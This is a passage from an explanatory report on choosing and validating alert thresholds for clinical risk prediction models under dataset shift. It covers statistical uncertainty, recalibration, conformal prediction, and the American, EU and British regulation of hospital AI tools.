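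A cutoff of 20%, set to fit the number of alerts the nurse can handle, loses some benefit but does no harm. The table shows that four more alerts a day would find 56 more patients with the event over the 100 days, and managers can weigh that gain against the cost of more staff time. However, neither spare capacity nor a sensitivity target is a good reason to set the cutoff below the harm–benefit threshold.

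Rare events make it harder to keep both sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) high. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) tested models that predict when intensive care patients will start drugs to raise their blood pressure. Only 0.2% of the test cases for its combined model were positive. With a cutoff chosen for at least 80% sensitivity, the PPV was 0.43%, so about one in 230 positive predictions was correct. At 70% sensitivity, this improved only to about one in 150.

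An analyst can produce such a table but shouldn't choose the threshold alone, because clinicians and patients should judge the harms and managers control the staffing. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, advise against measuring performance at a threshold unless clinical, patient or economic input, or a biological rationale, supports that threshold. They also recommend examining a range of acceptable thresholds. Keeping the software's default of 50% is also a choice, because it treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that clinical guideline panels generally recommend other thresholds.

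### How uncertain a local cutoff is

The standard error of a measured sensitivity is

SE = √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of events]

With 40 local events, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. With 200 events, the margin is about 5.5 points. Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a 95% interval no more than 10 points wide, which requires about 246 events for a sensitivity of 80%. At an event rate of 3%, a hospital would need roughly 8,200 patients.

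The same uncertainty affects a cutoff chosen to reach a target sensitivity, such as 80%. If the hospital sets the cutoff at the 32nd highest of 40 event scores, its true sensitivity follows a beta distribution with parameters 32 and 9, assuming that future patients resemble these 40. The average is 78%, slightly below the target, and the 95% range is 64% to 89%. With the 160th highest of 200 scores, the range is 74% to 85%. A hospital that wants to be at least 90% sure of reaching 80% has to use a lower cutoff, the 36th highest of 40 scores or the 168th highest of 200, which produces more false alerts.

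Tuning a cutoff on a handful of patients is close to guessing. *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders* (2026) describes adjusting cutoffs at new sites using as few as five patients, or just one of the two patients at the smallest site. Clinicians picked these patients before seeing any predictions, which prevents cherry-picking but doesn't reduce the noise. Even if all five patients had the condition and the cutoff were set at their lowest score, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 48%.

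An alert budget depends on all patients' scores, so a few weeks of data are enough to estimate the average number of alerts fairly well. A harm–benefit threshold depends on accurate recalibration. In the hypothetical hospital, an intercept estimated from 40 events could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in the odds, so a nominal risk of 10% could mean a real risk of anywhere from 7% to 13%. With 200 events, the range would be 9% to 11%. Such an error matters most for patients near the threshold, so *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) bases the decision to stop collecting data partly on how far patients' risks are from it.

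PPV is often quicker to confirm than sensitivity. At the 10% cutoff, the hypothetical hospital would need about 270 alerts to estimate its PPV of 23% to within 5 percentage points, which would take 45 days. Estimating its sensitivity of 45% with the same precision would require about 380 events, which would take 127 days, and the hospital would also have to find the events the alert missed.

### COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts

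Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested what local tuning achieves. They trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from vital signs and routine blood tests, with a separate model for each of four English hospital trusts. They then moved each model to the other trusts in three ways:

- They used the model and its threshold as they were.
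- They kept the model but reset the threshold to give 85% sensitivity in a local tuning sample.
- They fine-tuned the whole network on half of the local training data, then set the threshold in the same way.

They chose a sensitivity of 85% to exceed that of the tests in routine use, which they put at 57% for lateral flow tests and about 70% for PCR. The results below are averages over the models brought in from other trusts, measured on separate test patients.

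| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases for tuning | 145 | 439 | 93 | 30 |
| COVID-19 cases for testing | 2,012 | 384 | 91 | 29 |
| Sensitivity, as is | 0.757 | 0.672 | 0.710 | 0.862 |
| Sensitivity, new threshold | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| AUROC, as is or new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
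| AUROC, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |

In Birmingham, the new threshold raised mean sensitivity from 0.710 to 0.883, equivalent to detecting about 16 more of the 91 cases. The AUROC stayed at 0.860, so detecting the extra cases also meant more false positives. Sensitivity also became more consistent, with the imported models' confidence intervals ranging from 0.539 to 0.865 before the adjustment and from 0.772 to 0.962 afterwards.

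Oxford and Portsmouth still fell short of 0.85 after tuning. Oxford's tuning cases came from the first wave of the pandemic and its test cases from the second, so the patients had probably changed. Portsmouth had 439 tuning cases, so chance is unlikely to explain its whole gap. Yang and colleagues filled in missing values and rescaled the measurements separately for the tuning and test patients, which may have contributed to the shortfall at both trusts because it can shift the scores between choosing a threshold and testing it. A hospital should process both groups exactly as the live system will. Little can be concluded from Bedfordshire's results, since one patient more or less changes its sensitivity by over 3 percentage points.

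Of the three methods, fine-tuning gave the highest AUROC at every trust, but the gain was only 0.007 to 0.020, and sensitivity was about the same as with a new threshold alone. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's internals, which a commercial supplier may not allow. For a hospital mainly worried about missed cases, resetting the threshold achieved most of the improvement with much less effort.

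Yang and colleagues call all the methods clinically effective because at least 95.9% of unflagged patients were free of COVID-19. This standard is weak because a model that flagged nobody would have reached 95.6% at Birmingham, where only 4.4% of test patients had the disease.

### Matching the distribution of scores

Resetting a threshold to reach a target sensitivity requires known outcomes, which can take months or years to arrive in cancer screening. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that uses only scores. An analyst finds each new score's percentile among recent patients at the target hospital, replaces the score with the one at the same percentile at the source hospital, and keeps the original threshold. For a single threshold, this amounts to flagging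 the same share of patients as at the source hospital.

Roschewitz and colleagues tried matching on a model that detects breast cancer in mammograms, with a threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on one manufacturer's scanner. On three other manufacturers' scanners the AUROC held up, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. Matching largely restored the balance. The Youden index rose from 0.30 to 0.65 on the worst affected scanner but barely changed on the other two, where matching mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. About 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for matching. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each scanner.

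The method assumes that scores differ between the hospitals only because their equipment differs, that the model ranks patients equally well at both, and that the event rate is about the same. Breast screening programmes with similar populations may meet these conditions, but inpatients at two hospitals often won't.

The threshold in the earlier example has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it flags 17% of patients at a source hospital with an event rate of 10%. If the event rate at the target hospital is 25% and label shift is the only difference, the unchanged threshold would still find 80% of events and would flag 27.5% of patients. Matching would cut the share flagged to 17%, so sensitivity could be no higher than 68% even if every alert were correct. If the event rate were 2.5% instead, matching would raise the share flagged from 11.75% to 17%, and the PPV would fall from 17%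 to at most 15%. In both cases the matched scores would look like the source hospital's, hiding the difference in event rate that staff need to know about.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the hospital knows its event rate, they suggest resampling the source patients to that rate before matching. If it doesn't know why the scores have changed, they advise against correcting them automatically without further investigation.

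Score matching makes the opposite assumption to the algorithm by Saerens and colleagues, which treats every difference in scores as a difference in event rate. The two methods can move the threshold in opposite directions when applied to the same scores. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on the diagnosis of rare diseases, proves that scores alone cannot replace validation with known outcomes.

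### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a model abstain. Instead of a yes or no, it gives each patient a set of outcomes that may contain "event", "no event", both or neither. For a 90% target, the steps are:

1. For each of n calibration patients with known outcomes, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
2. Sort these errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the limit q.
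3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose error would be no more than q.

If q is 0.7, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% gets the set "no event", since the errors would be 0.2 for no event and 0.8 for an event. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% gets a set with both outcomes, so a clinician has to decide. Coverage, the share of new patients whose set contains the true outcome, will be at least 90% on average, even if the model is badly calibrated.

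The guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, so it generally fails when a hospital uses a q calibrated elsewhere. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for kidney disease models, which had a target of 90%, fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% in a different patient population. It recommends tracking coverage as a warning sign of dataset shift, although this also requires knowing patients' outcomes.

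Good overall coverage can also hide failures among the patients who matter most. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals, with different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. Because hospitals differ in what they record, the study set separate limits for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as urine output. This brought coverage in the two groups closer to 90% when the test hospitals were pooled. Within individual hospitals the improvement was smaller, and for one of three kinds of model the estimate showed a worsening, though it was not statistically significant. Part of the apparent gain in the pooled results came from hospitals with too much coverage offsetting hospitals with too little.

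For a model built from decision trees, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Around 10% of patients died, so a method can reach 90% coverage by predicting survival for nearly everyone. Setting separate limits for each combination of outcome and predicted risk raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%. But the sets for 64% of patients then included both death and survival, which leaves the decision to the clinician.

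Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tested a triage system that used a model of death from lung cancer within two years and released patients from review if their prediction set contained only "no event". They repeatedly split the target group of 123 patients, 28 of whom died, into separate samples for recalibration, setting the limit and testing. Without recalibration, every patient went to review. After an intercept update, only 42.5% did and overall coverage stayed at 91%, but the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

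Setting separate limits for deaths and survivors cut that figure to 1.7%, mainly by sending 96% of patients back to review. There were too few deaths to do better. With eight or fewer events, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so every set includes "event" and the system cannot release anyone. At the 23% event rate in these data, a hospital needs 55 calibration patients to have a 90% chance of at least nine events. At a 3% rate, it would need about 430, and nine events would still give only a very rough limit.

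## What regulators require and what hospitals do

As of December 2026, none of the main American, EU or British rules expressly requires a hospital to test a threshold on its own patients before using it. Most binding duties fall on developers.

| Rule or guidance | Who acts | Does it reach the threshold? | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Developer | Yes, as part of the device | Yes | In force |
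| US guidance on decision support software | Developer | Only indirectly | No | January 2026 |
| US guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Developer | Yes, if the plan includes it | Only once a plan is authorized | December 2024 |
| US disclosure rule for certified record software (HTI-1) | Developer | Not specifically | Yes, for certified products | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Hospital | Only if it leads to discrimination | Yes | May 2025 |
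| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospital | Through local validation | No | September 2025 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Mainly developer | Yes, as part of the device | Yes | May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, duties for medical devices | Developer, with some for the hospital | Yes, as part of the system | Not yet | August 2027 or later |
| British device law and NHS safety standards | Developer and hospital | As a safety risk | Yes | Newest part June 2025 |

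### Which models the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as a patient's record. It must also support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

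The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing guidance from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The older guidance excluded software that produces a risk score from the exemption. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* reports that the FDA removed that language and added a risk score to its examples of "enforcement discretion", where the agency chooses not to apply device requirements. But software doesn't qualify if it uses inputs with no established relevance to its recommendation, which could disqualify a model that has learned from the time of day staff took a blood sample.

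Alerts for acute conditions are still regulated as medical devices. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) lists software that detects sepsis or stroke from real-time data as not exempt from device regulation, while calculators of long-term risk can be exempt. A sepsis alert and a ten-year heart risk score could therefore face very different rules even if they use the same kind of model.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes a broader reading of the exemption, which the FDA issued without asking for public comment. For risk scores, the second view seems more accurate. The guidance is nonbinding,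 as Hooper Lundy's *FDA’s New Digital Health Guidance Signal Shift for Wellness Devices and CDS* (2026) notes, so a developer can't treat it as a guarantee.

If a model is a device, its developer has to show that it is safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA reviews any built-in threshold as well. The evidence comes from the developer's test sites, so another hospital can't use it to predict how many alerts to expect.

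### Changing a device after authorization

Recalibrating an authorized model or moving its threshold can change its performance enough to require a new FDA submission. The developer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission.

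The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, allows changes that differ between sites. A developer could therefore ask to re-estimate the intercept at each hospital, or to reset the threshold within a stated range, if it specifies the data and the acceptance criteria in advance. The changed device must keep its intended use.

The plan belongs to the developer. A hospital that wants to recalibrate a commercial device should ask whether the plan or the product's instructions allow it, because a statistically sound correction may still fall outside the authorization.

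### Disclosure rules for record software

Many predictive tools inside electronic health records have not been through device review. The most detailed federal requirements for these tools came from HTI-1, a rule the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized in December 2023. It applies to developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

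Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide a list of "source attributes", which include a tool's intended and out-of-scope uses and descriptions of its training and test data (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024)). Other attributes cover who externally validated the tool, in what setting, on whose data and with what results. But HTI-1 did not require anyone to carry out an external validation, and a developer without one could state that the information was unavailable. The developer also did not have to show that a threshold worked at the buyer's hospital.

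ONC has now removed these requirements in a new rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three provisions that start on 1 January 2027 (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*). Until then, HTI-1 applies. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC instead removed 14 and revised seven, but went ahead with removing the source attributes. ONC also dropped developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

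Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

Most people who commented on the disclosure proposal opposed it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. This is a good reply to ONC's first reason, because a buyer can use a developer's validation results to rule out a model before spending anything on a local test, even if clinicians never read them.

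Hospitals can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requesting them again with every model update. To assess a threshold, a hospital would also need details that a general description can easily omit, including the outcome definition, the rules for missing values, and sensitivity and PPV at several cutoffs for each test site. A large health system can probably insist on these terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

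### What American hospitals must do themselves

The nondiscrimination rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies directly to hospitals that receive federal funds. Since 1 May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital might compare sensitivity between groups to meet this duty, but a threshold that works equally badly in every group would not break the rule.

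Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to. This requirement works better for a broken pump than for a sepsis alert that never appeared, because staff may not know that a model should have flagged the patient.

The recommendations closest to local validation are voluntary. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations. The two organizations advise hospitals to ask suppliers how a tool was tested, check its performance in the setting where they will use it, and monitor it afterwards, more closely if it has more influence on care. They do not set a sample size or a calibration standard.

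The Joint Commission has since added a certification designed for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen (2026), *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Hughes (2026) reported in August that Hackensack Meridian Health was the first system to earn it. On 2 December, the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that covers governance, deployment and monitoring of AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries (2026), *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Such certificates can be evidence that a hospital has a process for checking its models, but not that any particular threshold is right.

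### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, requires developers to evaluate a device clinically before they sell it and to keep collecting evidence afterwards. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs review by an independent body. A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients can avoid many of these requirements, but it must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

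The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for devices that need this independent review. Three of them bear directly on dataset shift:

- Developers must use training, validation and test data that are sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical and clinical setting where the system will run.
- They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state the accuracy measures in the instructions for use.
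- They must monitor performance after sale.

Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital whose nurses leave the oxygen field blank for patients on oxygen could fall short of the input data requirement even if the model is sound.

A hospital that substantially modifies a system takes on the developer's duties. Changes that the developer planned and had assessed in advance do not count as substantial, an arrangement similar to the American change plans. A supplier that wants hospitals to set their own thresholds would benefit from including a permitted range in the original assessment.

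None of these AI Act duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted would apply them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028.

In Great Britain, developers must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Since 16 June 2025, stricter rules have required them to collect and assess data on how their devices perform in use. In England, NHS standard DCB0160 requires hospitals themselves to assess the clinical risks of health software before they deploy it and to keep that assessment up to date. A threshold that misses too many patients is an obvious hazard to include, but the standard doesn't prescribe a statistical test for it.

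### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the supplier of their record system. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models without reporting a local check of accuracy.

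Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they developed them themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. This means testing was less common where dataset shift is a greater concern. A hospital that developed its own model has already fitted it to local patients, while an independent hospital that bought one has more reason to worry about transfer and less money to investigate.

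ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy. These figures are self-reported, and an evaluation could range from a quick look at the AUROC to a silent trial. Neither figure shows how many hospitals checked calibration or chose a local threshold. Wong and colleagues still report that hospitals commonly implement sepsis prediction tools without internal validation.

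### Who should do the testing, and who should pay

A central test, by the developer or a regulator, spreads the cost over every hospital that buys the model and can include enough patients to measure calibration precisely. For the second version of its sepsis model, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and Wong and colleagues later found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. Epic's figures were a reasonable guide to how well the model would rank patients, but a hospital could not have used them to determine whether it needed a threshold of 14 or 37 to reach 60% sensitivity. The figures were also hard for outsiders to examine, since Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as the source.

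Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2023) that independent laboratories test models on data from many institutions, so that each hospital would not have to build its own team. Critics worry that large health systems and technology companies would run the laboratories and evaluate their competitors' models. A laboratory's data may also come mostly from academic hospitals, in which case a small rural hospital would learn little about how a model would perform on its own patients.

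Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by sharing the method instead of patient data. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each health system and pooled only the results. A shared service could likewise supply hospitals with the code, the outcome definition and help with interpretation. ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, is looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use, and says it will work with the FDA. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, advises buyers to agree on how they would notice that a device was failing and who would have the authority to switch it off.

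The main objection to local testing is the staff time it takes. For the hypothetical hospital that scored 100 patients a day, raising the cutoff from 5% to 10% reduced alerts from 14 to 6 a day and increased net benefit. If staff spend five minutes on each alert, the change saves about 243 hours a year. Reviewing 300 charts at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, so even a test that needed this much review could save more time than it took within months. At a hospital a tenth of the size, the same change would save only 24 hours a year, but an equally precise review would still need 300 charts.

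Part of the work takes little effort even there. Counting the alerts a threshold would produce requires no chart review, and in 2024 Epic released free software for evaluating models on a hospital's own data. Hospitals can also record how often staff overrule a model. In Texas, a Medicare pilot used AI to screen requests for treatment approval. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These were insurance decisions, not clinical alerts, but measuring the gap required a record of both the AI's decisions and the clinicians'.

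Arguably, developers should pay for the multi-site tests and for the tools hospitals need to repeat them, because developers profit from each additional sale and can spread the cost across sales. Hospitals would still have to supply the clinicians who review charts and decide how many false alerts are acceptable. Small hospitals may have no realistic way to cover that cost without public funding or a larger partner hospital.
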